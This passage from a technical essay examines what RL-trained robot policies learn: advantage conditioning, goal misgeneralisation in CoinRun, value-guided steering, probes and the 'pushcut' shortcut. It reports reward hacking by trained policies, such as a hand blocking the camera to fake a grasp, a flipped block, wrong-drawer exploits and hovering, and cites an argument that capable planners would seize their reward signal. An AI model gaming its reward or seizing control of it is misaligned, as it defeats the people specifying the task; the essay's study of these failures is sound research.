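| Policy | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Recap, label set to "high" | 30.8 |
| Recap, label set to "low" | 21.5 |
| Imitation of the same 500 rollouts, no label | 18.2 |
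| The policy that collected the rollouts | 36.0 |
| SFT on 100 expert demonstrations, trained for longer | 48.6 |

The first two rows come from identical weights, so changing one word in the prompt changed how often the robot succeeded. The policy had therefore learned to distinguish between the labels. The third row shows that training with labels led to a higher success rate than plain imitation on the same data. As in the original Recap experiments, neither comparison isolates the critic's contribution.

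The meaning of the "high" label is also unclear. Every moment of a failed attempt had the lowest possible return, so its advantage could never be above zero, though it came close whenever the critic already predicted failure. The 320 failed attempts each ran to the 600-step limit. Unless the 180 successes averaged more than about 450 steps, they supplied fewer than 30% of the moments, and some "high" labels must have gone to attempts that were already lost. The two successes that the report illustrates took 142 and 176 steps.

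The Recap policy also did worse than the policy that collected its data. The students trained it only on those rollouts, 64% of which were failures, and left out the expert demonstrations. The report covers one simulated task, with one training run per method. It is decent evidence that advantage conditioning works outside Physical Intelligence, but it doesn't show that the policy shares the critic's objective.

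### The case that it does not

A Recap policy learns about the critic's evaluations only through labels on situations in the data. Suppose the critic would correctly give a low value to a blue shirt folded with its collar down. If the policy's data includes orange shirts but no blue ones, the policy never learns of this evaluation and has to generalise from the orange shirts in its own way.

Some of the policy's preferences come from expert corrections, which Recap labels positive automatically, rather than from the critic. Suppose a hesitant regrasp appears 60 times in corrections and 40 times in autonomous practice, and the critic labels only 10 of those 40 positive. The regrasp then has a positive label 70% of the time. If 40% of all labels are positive, the policy's log-ratio for the regrasp is +0.56, even though the critic gave negative labels to three quarters of the examples it evaluated.

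There is also a more general argument that training can produce a goal different from the one it optimises. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the best-known version in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They consider training that produces a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call the training objective the base objective and the network's internal one the mesa-objective. Training tests only how the network performs in training situations, so it can't distinguish a mesa-objective that matches the base objective from one that merely leads to the same actions in those situations.

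One objection is that this definition demands a lot. A robot could reliably fold cloth into neat rectangles through thousands of learned responses to particular wrinkles, with no internal search and no stored objective. Current VLA policies may well work this way. Flow matching refines each chunk of actions in several steps, but a chunk covers about a second of motion, and the process doesn't compare finished folds. The objection limits where the theory applies, but it offers little reassurance about the robot, because a policy of learned responses can also consistently produce the wrong outcome.

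In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues against assuming that a trained agent wants reward. In policy-gradient training, reward appears only in the update rule, where it strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. The resulting agent may care about coins, or about moving right, without representing reward at all. The same reasoning applies to a critic's estimates, which also appear only in the update. Recap differs slightly because its policy receives the word "positive" as an input. But the robot gets that input whatever it does, so it has nothing to gain by acting to obtain it.

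The argument is weaker for agents that plan. An agent that predicts the reward of several plans and carries out the best one is literally pursuing predicted reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently capable planner, uncertain about exactly what produces its reward, would have reason to take control of the reward signal. Their argument depends on assumptions about planning and learning that a network producing one-second motions doesn't obviously meet. Turner's description seems closer for present robot policies, but it doesn't identify which outcome the training has strengthened. To find out, we would need experiments that distinguish between the candidate outcomes.

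### The coin and the end of the level

The standard experiment uses CoinRun, the coin-collecting video game described earlier. In the ordinary game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on such levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and no other reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still ran competently to the end of the level, often missing the coin on the way.

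The specified reward was correct, and the agent always received it for getting the coin. In every training level, "get the coin" and "go to the end" required the same behaviour, and the second goal was apparently easier to learn.

A success rate can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 generated levels. When the coin was moved, a baseline agent got it 55.5% of the time, and the standard agent got it only 3.63 percentage points more often. The paper suggests that even this small lead may come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent can evidently collect many coins just because they lie in its path.

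More varied training reduces the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents became less likely to ignore the coin as training placed it at random more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduces the original failure and also finds that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

The orange T-shirt task resembles the original CoinRun, because the shirt always starts in the same place and several descriptions of the goal fit every success. The 20% result suggests that modest variation might be enough to separate these descriptions. But a shirt has many more accidental patterns than a coin does, and varying its position wouldn't distinguish a preference for collars from a preference for orange patches.

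The coin experiments measure where the agent goes, so they show what its policy learned. A critic trained on the same levels might assign higher value near the coin or near the end of the level, and this needn't match what the policy pursues. The two are more likely to agree when they share a network, as in the agent that Hilton and colleagues studied, than in Recap, where the critic is separate and much smaller. But Amin and colleagues built both the policy and the critic from Gemma 3, a family of vision-language models from Google, so the same visual features may be easy for both to learn.

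### When the critic chooses the action

The link is much tighter when a robot consults the critic as it acts. Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Your Generalists*, introduced a method of this kind, called value-guided policy steering (V-GPS). It leaves the policy's weights alone and works in three steps:

1. The policy proposes $K$ different actions for the current camera image and instruction.
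2. A critic $Q(s,a,\ell)$ scores each one.
3. The robot takes the action with the highest score, or picks one at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/\beta}$.

The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the critic's scores affect which action the policy chooses. If two actions score −0.2 and −0.3, a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives the higher-scoring one a 73% chance of being chosen, and a $\beta$ of 0.01 makes it almost certain to be chosen.

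With a large number of proposals, the robot's behaviour approaches

$$\pi_{\text{steered}}(a \mid s,\ell) \propto \pi(a \mid s,\ell)\, e^{Q(s,a,\ell)/\beta},$$

which is the best policy for the critic's scores under a penalty for departing from the original policy. The combined system therefore does pursue what the critic values, within the range of what the policy proposes. If engineers correct the critic, the robot's choices change at the next step, and nobody has to retrain the policy.

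The policy may propose only a narrow range of actions for the critic to choose from. If it always proposes the same action, the critic has no effect on the choice. If it proposes a good grasp 5% of the time, ten proposals include at least one good grasp in only 40% of cases, while fifty include one in 92%.

Nakamoto and colleagues trained their critic on about 175,000 recorded episodes from two kinds of robot. They had no reward labels, so they treated the last three steps of every recording as success and all earlier steps as not yet successful. The critic therefore learned to value situations that resemble the end of a demonstration. It also had to score actions that the recordings don't contain, so they trained it with calibrated Q-learning, which lowers the scores of unfamiliar actions, though not below the value of a reference policy.

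On a real robot arm, steering raised the average success rate of Octo, an open robot policy, from 24% to 44% over six tasks. The clearest case was placing a mushroom on a cloth, where Octo alone tended to let go too early. The critic gave higher values to keeping the gripper closed until the mushroom was over the cloth, and success rose from 35% to 70%. All the task results are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts per task, so the average is more reliable than the result for any single task.

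In simulation, the same critic raised the average success rate of each of the five policies that Nakamoto and colleagues tried, although some gains were tiny and success fell on some tasks. A small version of Octo rose from 49% to 84% at putting an aubergine in a basket, but fell from 52% to 46% at putting a spoon on a towel. OpenVLA's average rose only from 24% to 27%.

The policy inside such a system is unchanged, so if someone removes the critic, Octo goes back to dropping the mushroom. The critic is therefore better evidence of the combined system's goals than of the policy's own.

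### What researchers have found inside VLA policies

Researchers can also look for something like a critic inside the policy itself. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, recorded 1,400 successful and failed attempts at simulated tabletop tasks. They gave each frame a target of $0.99^{k}$ if the attempt succeeded $k$ steps later, and 0 if it failed. Then they trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, to predict the target without changing the network. The table shows how much of the variation in the target the best probe explained ($R^2$):

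| Source of the features | New attempts at familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| π0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| The robot's own joint readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |

When Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of frames from the same task and the same time step, the π0.5 probe put 92% of the pairs in the right order, so its predictions didn't depend only on elapsed time or on which task it was.

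But DINOv2 and CLIP are general image networks that were not trained to control robots, and their features did almost as well. Most of what the probes found is probably visible in the image, such as whether the bowl is on the plate. The poor result for π0, a capable policy, also suggests that a policy can perform well even when success is not easy to read from its features, unless the features were extracted incorrectly. These probes, like the failure detectors described earlier, are therefore weak evidence about the policy's goals.

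Zhang and colleagues also used their probe to choose actions. At each decision, π0.5 proposed 16 action chunks. The program tried the first five actions of each chunk in the simulator, restored the scene, and used the probe to select a chunk to carry out. Success on a plate-pushing task rose from 26.7% to 44.3%. If π0.5 had already been choosing the actions that its own features associate with success, the probe should have made little difference. This suggests that π0.5 does not fully use the information about success that its features contain.

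The selection depended on the simulator's results as well as the probe. If any of the 16 trials completed the task, the program considered only those. Otherwise it added the simulator's reward to the probe's score. Some of the improvement must come from knowing these outcomes in advance, and it is hard to tell how much. The gains also didn't appear on every task.

Changing a policy's activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found internal directions related to ideas such as speed, and changed how a robot moved by strengthening them. But speed is only a way of moving, so a direction that switched the robot from one intended outcome to another would be better evidence about its goals.

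Another approach is to find out what reinforcement learning changes. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, compared the weights of several flow-matching policies before and after training, mostly with PPO. In π0.5, the most striking changes were in a component they call the timestep modules, which make up about 28% of the action expert. These modules take in only $\tau$, the stage of the process from noise to motion, and adjust the activations $h$ in each layer:

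$$z = (1 + s_\tau)\odot \text{RMS}(h) + b_\tau .$$

Here $\text{RMS}(h)$ is a rescaled version of the activations, $s_\tau$ stretches them, and $b_\tau$ shifts them. A third output, not shown, controls how strongly each layer contributes. If the policy uses five steps, the modules produce the same five sets of adjustments regardless of the camera images or the instruction.

To measure how much these adjustments matter, Oh and colleagues combined weights from before and after reinforcement learning. The figures are success rates in percent:

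| Policy and benchmark | Before | After | New timestep modules, old weights elsewhere | Old timestep modules, new weights elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 87.7 | 96.5 | 95.1 | 90.5 |
| π0.5, ManiSkill | 42.2 | 89.1 | 87.5 | 49.4 |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 42.8 | 69.2 | 69.6 | 54.6 |
| π0.5, CALVIN | 61.8 | 87.7 | 87.0 | 62.7 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO | 54.4 | 90.3 | 61.3 | 57.9 |

For π0.5, changes to the timestep modules alone account for nearly all of the improvement. In these modules, six to thirty directions capture 95% of the change in a typical weight matrix, compared with 250 to 650 after ordinary imitation. Keeping only the top four directions preserves most of the gain. In GR00T N1.5, a policy from Nvidia, by contrast, neither the changes to the timestep modules nor the changes to the rest of the network help much on their own.

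A handful of fixed adjustments can't contain a copy of the critic, because the critic's output depends on the image. The improvement in π0.5 looks more like a change in how the policy turns what it already perceives into motion. The same adjustment can still have different effects in different scenes, because later layers combine it with camera input. So the result doesn't rule out a change in the policy's learned goal, but it suggests that most of what was needed was already in the policy before reinforcement learning began.

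Oh and colleagues' probe results are consistent with this. They measured the policy's activations along the directions of the new shifts and used the results to predict success on tasks that weren't used to train the probe. For the policy before reinforcement learning, the AUROC was at least 98.6% on four of five benchmarks and 74.2% on the fifth. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because it averages over the whole attempt, including everything after a mistake.

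Pushing the finished policy's activations toward their average in successful attempts raised its success rate by another 2 to 4 percentage points, while random pushes of the same size had little effect or lowered it slightly. The published percentages are consistent with 150 attempts per benchmark, which would make each gain three to six extra successes. All five benchmarks improved, so the effect is probably real but small.

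The simplicity of the weight changes may have little to do with reward. PPO trains the policy only at the few values of $\tau$ that the robot uses, whereas ordinary imitation draws $\tau$ from the whole range. When Oh and colleagues trained a policy by imitation at those values alone, the changes were similarly simple. Recap's flow-matching loss covers the whole range, so its changes to a policy may look quite different.

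## What does a new behaviour such as pushing instead of grasping reveal?

Some policies trained with SimpleVLA-RL learned to push an object that was picked up in every demonstration of the task. Li and colleagues called this "pushcut", short for push-driven shortcut. The case is simpler than most because GRPO trains no critic, and success earned a reward of 1 however the robot moved the object. Any preference for pushing had to come from the success check, the training method and what the policy could already do.

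### What the pictures show

The clearest case is "move can pot", a RoboTwin 2.0 task in which the robot moves a can to a spot next to a pot. In all the demonstrations, the robot grasps the can, carries it and puts it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can into place. Li and colleagues report the same change in "place a2b left" and "place a2b right", where the robot has to put object A beside object B.

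The evidence consists of example rollouts from two tasks. Neither the 2025 nor the ICLR 2026 version of the paper reports how often the policy pushed, so pushing could be its usual method or an occasional one. Li and colleagues call pushing more efficient, but they don't compare its speed or success rate with that of grasping.

The overall success rates for these tasks, in percent, are:

| Task | 100 demonstrations: SFT → after RL | 1,000 demonstrations: SFT → after RL |
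|---|---|---|
| Move can pot | 9.4 → 51.6 | 28.1 → 61.2 |
| Place a2b left | 7.8 → 25.0 | 37.5 → 45.3 |
| Place a2b right | 7.8 → 27.2 | 28.7 → 37.5 |

The can task improved a lot, but with 1,000 demonstrations "place a2b left" had the smallest gain of the 12 RoboTwin 2.0 tasks in the main results. Both a2b policies still failed more than half the time. If they usually pushed, pushing was not very reliable there.

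### Where the first push could have come from

The evidence supports the claim that pushing was absent from the demonstrations of these tasks, but not the broader claim in the paper's abstract that pushcut goes beyond anything in the policy's previous training. The policy is based on OpenVLA, which had already been trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of robot recordings from many laboratories. That collection includes LanguageTable, the block-pushing dataset mentioned earlier, so OpenVLA's training data very probably included robots pushing things.

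The policy needed the grasping demonstrations before it could learn to push, though. When the policy had only been pre-trained, Li and colleagues saw no behaviour relevant to these tasks, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reinforce.

Pushing may have started with missed grasps. A policy that imitates the demonstrations reaches for the can, closes the gripper and moves toward the pot. If the gripper closes beside the can instead of around it, the same arm movement can push the can along the table. Some of these accidents would leave the can in the right place and earn a reward of 1. This is a guess, but it would explain how demonstrations of grasping could lead to pushing without help from pre-training.

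Engineers could check how often the SFT policy already pushes by running it many times. If 1,000 rollouts contained no pushes, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%. Even a rate of 0.3% might be enough for RL to reinforce pushing. Li and colleagues appear to use 512 rollouts per update (64 scenes with eight rollouts each), so pushing would still occur once or twice per update on average.

### Why training can favour pushing

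Suppose the policy pushes in a share $q$ of its rollouts and grasps in the rest. If pushes succeed with probability $p_{\text{push}}$ and grasps with probability $p_{\text{grasp}}$, the expected reward is

$$J = q\,p_{\text{push}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{grasp}} .$$

Let $z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ be the log-odds of pushing, which training can raise or lower. Then

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = q(1-q)\,(p_{\text{push}} - p_{\text{grasp}}).$$

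Whether training makes pushing more or less common depends only on which method succeeds more often. GRPO's division by the spread of the scores mainly changes the speed of learning. If pushes succeed 60% of the time and grasps 28%, pushing becomes more common, but the factor $q(1-q)$ makes this slow at first. The factor is about 0.02 when the policy pushes in 2% of rollouts and 0.25 when it pushes in half of them, so the pressure toward pushing is about 13 times weaker at 2%. If grasping improves quickly in the meantime, pushing may never take over.

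Training favours behaviours according to how often they succeed during practice, when the policy samples its actions at a temperature of 1.6. In the final tests, Li and colleagues had the policy always take its most likely action. The randomness of sampling probably spoils a precise grasp more often than a push. In a made-up example, if grasping succeeded 50% of the time without the randomness and 25% with it, and pushing succeeded 45% and 40% of the time, training would favour pushing even though the finished robot would do better by grasping.

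Time limits could also favour pushing. Li and colleagues write that training gradually eliminates less efficient behaviours. Although they reward fast and slow successes equally, they stop each rollout after 200, 400 or 800 steps, depending on the task. The can task typically takes 151 steps. If its limit was 200, a robot that missed its first grasp would have little time for a second, but might still have time for a quick push. The GRPO objective's preference for short successes, described earlier, could have the same effect.

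### Exploration and other new behaviours

SimpleVLA-RL includes several changes meant to make the policy try more varied behaviour, and some of them could plausibly help a rare push survive. If a single choice between two tokens decided whether to grasp or push, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.6 would increase a 2% chance of pushing to about 8%. Removing the KL penalty could matter even more. With the success rates above and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for changing how often the policy uses each method, the best share of pushing is

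$$q^* = \frac{0.02\,e^{0.60/\beta}}{0.02\,e^{0.60/\beta} + 0.98\,e^{0.28/\beta}} .$$

This is about 4% for $\beta = 0.5$ and 33% for $\beta = 0.1$. Without a penalty, the best policy always pushes.

Whether these changes produced pushcut is unknown. Li and colleagues tested each of them on LIBERO-Long, where success was slightly higher without the KL penalty, but they don't report how any of the changes affected the robot's movements. To find the cause, someone would have to repeat the can experiment with each change removed in turn and count the pushes.

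Some researchers deliberately limit this kind of discovery. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes training a VLA policy inside a world model while keeping it close to its pre-trained behaviour, so that reinforcement learning refines the details of actions the policy can already perform. Staying close also makes it harder for the policy to exploit the world model's errors.

Other work measures how much variety reinforcement learning creates, and the results seem to conflict at first. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT with GRPO on LIBERO-Object. Its rollouts became steadily more alike, while success levelled off early. They then collected 1,024 rollouts per update and trained only on the most varied 512. This worked about as well as training on all 1,024 and much better than training on 512 ordinary rollouts.

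Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from SimpleVLA-RL's, looked at successful rollouts separately in *Many Ways to Succeed*. Their training on simulated tasks raised π0's success rate from 41% to 75% and π0.5's from 52% to 77%. Rollouts as a whole became more alike, as Kong and colleagues had found, but the successful ones became more varied. Both can happen if the many ways of failing become rare while the ways of succeeding become more varied.

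Much of this variety was already present before reinforcement learning. Li, Liu and colleagues ran π0 up to 256 times from each of 32 starting situations. Given enough attempts, the SFT policy was nearly as likely as the RL-trained policy to succeed at least once, and reinforcement learning mainly reduced the number of attempts needed. A behaviour that occurs in 2% of rollouts has a 15% chance of appearing in eight attempts and a 99% chance of appearing in 256. They also found that the RL-trained policy covered a wide range of solutions with few attempts. However, they defined that range by the SFT policy's successes, so a push that the SFT policy never produced would not count.

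The two teams also propose ways to increase variety, with different implications for pushing. Kong and colleagues sort the demonstrations into six clusters and give the policy a token for each, to prompt different behaviour during practice. In a clothes-folding task, one cluster contained rollouts that straightened a crooked garment first, and another contained ones that smoothed it afterwards. The method raised the average success rate on LIBERO from 96.8% to 98.2% with the same amount of practice. But if the robot grasps the can in every demonstration, the tokens probably stand for different ways of grasping, and none of them would prompt a push.

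By contrast, Li, Liu and colleagues reward unusual successes directly. They compare each rollout with the others from the same starting situation, using a measure that allows for differences in speed, and give successful rollouts a diversity score $\hat d$ from 0 to 1. The total reward is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\gamma^{L}\, y\,\hat d ,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $L$ is the number of action chunks and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. If five grasps and one push succeed, the push will probably get the largest bonus, so the two methods no longer earn the same reward. In conditions outside the training range, this raised average success from 48.1% to 53.4% for π0 and from 71.1% to 73.1% for π0.5, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. On a real two-armed robot, it rose from 64.1% to 73.3%. Knowing more than one way to succeed may therefore help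 when conditions change.

They also claim that the bonus, a form of potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. That seems doubtful, because the guarantee requires the potential to be zero when the task ends, and here the bonus is the potential that remains at the end. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and no discounting, a policy that always succeeds in the same way scores about 1, while one that succeeds 90% of the time with an average diversity score of 0.5 scores $0.9 \times 1.25 = 1.125$. The bonus can therefore favour a policy that fails more often.

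### Three readings of the push

Li and colleagues regard pushing as an effective new strategy that the policy found because the reward left it free to explore. That is reasonable if people only want the can next to the pot. If the can is open and full of soup, they would probably object to pushing it. The demonstrations don't show whether people cared how the can was moved, because grasping could be the required method or just one convenient way to do the job.

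Pushcut also confirms that the reward never required grasping and that a policy can find another way to earn it in practice, but it reveals little about what the policy has learned to pursue.

The switch from grasping to pushing doesn't by itself show that the policy aims at the can's final position. We would expect the same switch from a person who cared only about the result, but training would produce it even if nothing in the policy represented that result, because training strengthens whatever movements happen to end with the can beside the pot. The flexibility could come entirely from the training process, which tried many rollouts and kept the successful ones. To count as having learned a goal, the finished policy must also be able to get the can beside the pot when its usual method fails.

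Pushing could instead be a reinforced motor habit, such as "put the gripper behind the can and sweep toward the pot". Li and colleagues tested the policy in 100 new scenes with varied clutter, lighting and table heights, so if pushes account for many of the successes, the habit can't be one fixed movement. It would have to use the camera to find the can and the pot. But whenever pushing works, a camera-guided habit produces the same rollouts as a goal about the can's position. Li and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each RoboTwin 2.0 task, so the can policy never had to choose between putting the can next to the pot and putting it somewhere else. Training therefore did little to make it represent the goal separately.

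### Experiments that could separate a goal from a habit

A good experiment changes the scene so that the habit and the goal lead to different behaviour. The tests in this table are proposals, not published results:

| Change to the can task | Policy that aims at the can's final position | Policy with a camera-guided pushing habit |
|---|---|---|
| A ridge blocks the direct path, with a gap at one end | Pushes the can through the gap or lifts it over | Keeps pushing against the ridge |
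| The can is open and full of water | May push and spill | Pushes and spills |
| The instruction says to lift the can | May lift or push | Pushes |
| The pot moves a little during the push | Pushes toward the new position | Also pushes toward the new position |
| The pot moves to the other side of the can | Takes the arm around the can and pushes back | Keeps pushing the wrong way or stops |
| The can starts next to the pot | Leaves it there | Pushes it anyway |

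The ridge is probably the most useful test. Its gap lets the robot succeed by pushing alone, which matters because reinforcement learning may have damaged the policy's ability to grasp. Without the gap, a policy that aimed at the final position but could no longer grasp would get stuck just like one that pushed out of habit. Lifting the can over the ridge would be even better evidence that the policy aims at the final position, since the robot would have switched to a different method.

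A ridge also makes the scene look unfamiliar, and the policy might fail for that reason alone. A simulator can separate the two effects by using a visible ridge that the can passes through, or an invisible ridge that blocks it. With the invisible ridge, the robot's only clue is that the can has stopped moving. A policy that pushes out of habit would keep pushing, whereas one that aims for the final position should eventually try something else. With 100 attempts per condition, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points between success rates could easily be due to chance.

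An open can of water tests which outcome the policy pursues. A policy whose only goal was the can's position would spill the water as readily as one that pushed out of habit. If the robot carried the can upright when it was full and pushed it when it was empty, this would suggest a broader goal that included the contents. The reward would not have taught the policy that goal, so it would probably have come from the demonstrations or pre-training. A fragile can that breaks when pushed would be a similar test.

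The instruction to lift mainly tests whether the robot can still grasp and whether it follows the wording. If it lifts the can when told to, it can still grasp, which makes its failure to grasp at the ridge more informative. If it pushes anyway, it may have learned to ignore the wording. RoboTwin 2.0 varies the wording of its instructions during training. If some of them told the robot to pick up the can, a push would still have earned a reward of 1, teaching the policy to ignore those words.

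Moving the pot requires careful timing, because the policy outputs actions in chunks of 25 and the robot can't react until the next chunk begins. The whole task takes about six chunks. A small movement of the pot rules out only a fixed motion, because a camera-guided habit would follow the pot too. Moving the pot to the other side of the can is a more demanding test, since the arm must first stop pushing and go around the can.

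The last test, with the can already in place, is easy to run, but a push would be hard to interpret because the simulator ends a rollout as soon as the task succeeds, so the policy has never practised leaving a finished task alone. If the robot leaves the can alone, it may have frozen in an unfamiliar scene, so the engineer should then move the can away and check that the robot starts to work.

Engineers should run the same tests on the SFT policy. If it works around failed grasps before any reinforcement learning, it probably acquired its goal from the people it imitated, and the reward only changed how it pursues that goal.

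## When do robot policies exploit errors in their reward, and what does that show?

A policy can exploit its reward when the reward favours something that people don't want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under the reward that people really want, and $J_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ its return under the reward used in training. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

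$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi') > J_{\text{train}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

A training reward is hackable if moving from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ would raise the training score and make the real result worse. If every possible policy counts, including those that act partly at random, a training reward avoids this only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Most practical rewards are therefore hackable to some degree, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also notes. In practice, it matters whether training finds the harmful change. The usual sign that it has is that the training score keeps rising while people's measure of success stalls or falls.

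Two early cases used simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed a way to train on people's preferences between video clips. A robot meant to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people judging. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues trained an arm to stack a red block on a blue one, with a reward based partly on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

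### Exploits with and without a falling success rate

In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, training on Robometer's score raised both successes and wrong-drawer failures, so the usual sign of reward exploitation is missing. Whether the result is worse depends on how people value each outcome. Suppose opening the right drawer is worth 1, opening the wrong one −1 and any other failure 0. The average was 0.172 − 0.141 = 0.031 before training and 0.274 − 0.250 = 0.024 after 5,040 practice attempts, so by this measure the policy got no better. Training on the simulator's measure of completion instead raised the average to 0.154.

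Robometer scores also rank the policies differently than success rate alone does. Over eight training runs with each reward, the policies trained on Robometer scored 0.056 higher on Robometer than those trained on completion, but succeeded 4.5 percentage points less often.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues found the more familiar pattern. They froze the policy and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy to turn into actions. The table shows one of two runs with GRPO, and the other was similar:

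| Selector | Average Robometer score | Successes out of 64 | Wrong-drawer failures out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 12 | 8 |
| Trained on Robometer | 0.79 | 4 | 54 |
| Trained on true completion | 0.62 | 54 | 1 |

A selector can put nearly all its weight on the few sequences with the highest scores, so Robometer's mistakes matter most at the top of its range. In a related drawer study of 20,992 attempts, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest.

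The behaviour also carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran policies trained in simulation on a real cabinet built to match, with 120 trials for each kind of training. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% after training on Robometer and to 20.0% after training on completion.

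### Success detectors and progress rewards

In a simpler case, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a general vision-language model as a success detector in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. The detector watched each attempt and gave a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. In a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg, the average reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. They noticed this by comparing the detector's reward with the simulator's. The detector often reported success too early, for example while the robot was still picking up the object.

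On clips from three expert demonstrations of a different task, placing a can, the detector reported success in 26.1% of the clips where the can was not yet in place. That error rate is not extreme, and if the errors were random, a real success would still earn more on average than a failure. But if the detector consistently reports success during the pick-up, a policy can learn to get that far and stop.

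*ConRFT* (2025) describes a similar risk for VLA policies trained on real robots. Its reward comes from a classifier trained for each task, and a robot might move its gripper to a place where the classifier wrongly reports success. The paper raises this as a possibility and does not present a measured case.

Rewards for progress might encourage a robot to hover just short of the goal. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) derives this from a reward equal to the change in a progress estimate $\Phi$, which runs from 0 to 1. With a discount $\gamma$, the return over $T$ steps is

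$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-1}\Phi(s_k) + \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_T).$$

The middle term grows with the time spent at high progress. The paper concludes that the policy should reach a high-progress state quickly and stay there instead of completing the task. That conclusion is too strong, because a robot that stays at 0.9 progress earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 at each step, while finishing would earn another 0.1.

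Hovering can still pay if finishing is risky. Suppose a robot holds a peg over a hole, at a progress of 0.9. A successful insertion raises progress to 1, while a failed one drops the peg, returns progress to 0 and leaves no time for another attempt. If insertion fails with probability $p$, trying it earns (ignoring the discount)

$$0.1(1-p) - 0.9p = 0.1 - p.$$

When insertion fails more than 10% of the time, this reward favours holding the peg above the hole until time runs out. A reward for success alone would always favour attempting the insertion.

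Lu and colleagues say one aim of their process reward model for VLA policies is to avoid reward hacking. The policy also receives the simulator's success reward, so a real success always earns extra reward. The success rate on their benchmark rose, so the learned reward evidently didn't draw the policy away from the task. But the drawer experiment shows that a higher success rate can't rule out a particular kind of exploit.

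### Policies that practise in a learned world model

A policy trained in a world model can also exploit the model's prediction errors, such as a prediction that a grasp will hold when it would slip in reality. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such errors as a central obstacle to training VLA policies this way.

They give two reasons why such errors grow. The model predicts a rollout piece by piece, using its own frames as input for the next piece, so a small early error affects everything after it. And as the policy improves during training, its actions become less like those the world model learned from, so the model's predictions can be poor.

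Jiang and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT with GRPO in a video model and compared it with WMPO, an earlier method that also practises entirely in a learned world model. Each method could use 2,500 rollouts from the LIBERO simulator for each set of ten tasks. These are the success rates when the policy started from one demonstration per task:

| Training | LIBERO average (%) | LIBERO-Long (%) |
|---|---|---|
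| SFT only | 40.5 | 13.8 |
| GRPO in the simulator itself | 44.6 | 14.6 |
| WMPO | 50.9 | 13.8 |
| WoVR | 69.5 | 35.8 |

WMPO gained nothing on the longest tasks, where the world model's prediction errors have the most time to build up. This could be because the policy exploited those errors, or because the errors were random and the policy learned nothing from them. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by tracking the same policy's success rate in the world model and on the real task during training. If the policy were exploiting errors, its success rate would rise in the world model but not on the real task.

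According to Jiang and colleagues, both WMPO and World-Env largely treat the world model as a drop-in simulator. *HaWMPO* (2026) says that errors accumulate over long predictions. *WoVR+* (2026) argues more broadly that existing methods either don't explicitly address the reliability of training in a world model or deal with one problem at a time.

WISE, the method by Zhang and colleagues that scores imagined rollouts, limits the harm from errors by starting from a real image, predicting only a short way ahead and training only on the first action chunk. On three simulated tasks, using the world model at 28 states near important contacts led to 68.3% success, compared with 60.4% at 138 states. Choosing 28 states at random led to 59.1%, so the improvement came from choosing useful states, not just from using fewer.

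Ordinary simulators have errors too. A policy might learn a grasp that holds only because the simulated friction is too high. This could partly explain why SimpleVLA-RL's policies transfer unevenly to real robots, but so could visual differences between the simulated and real scenes.

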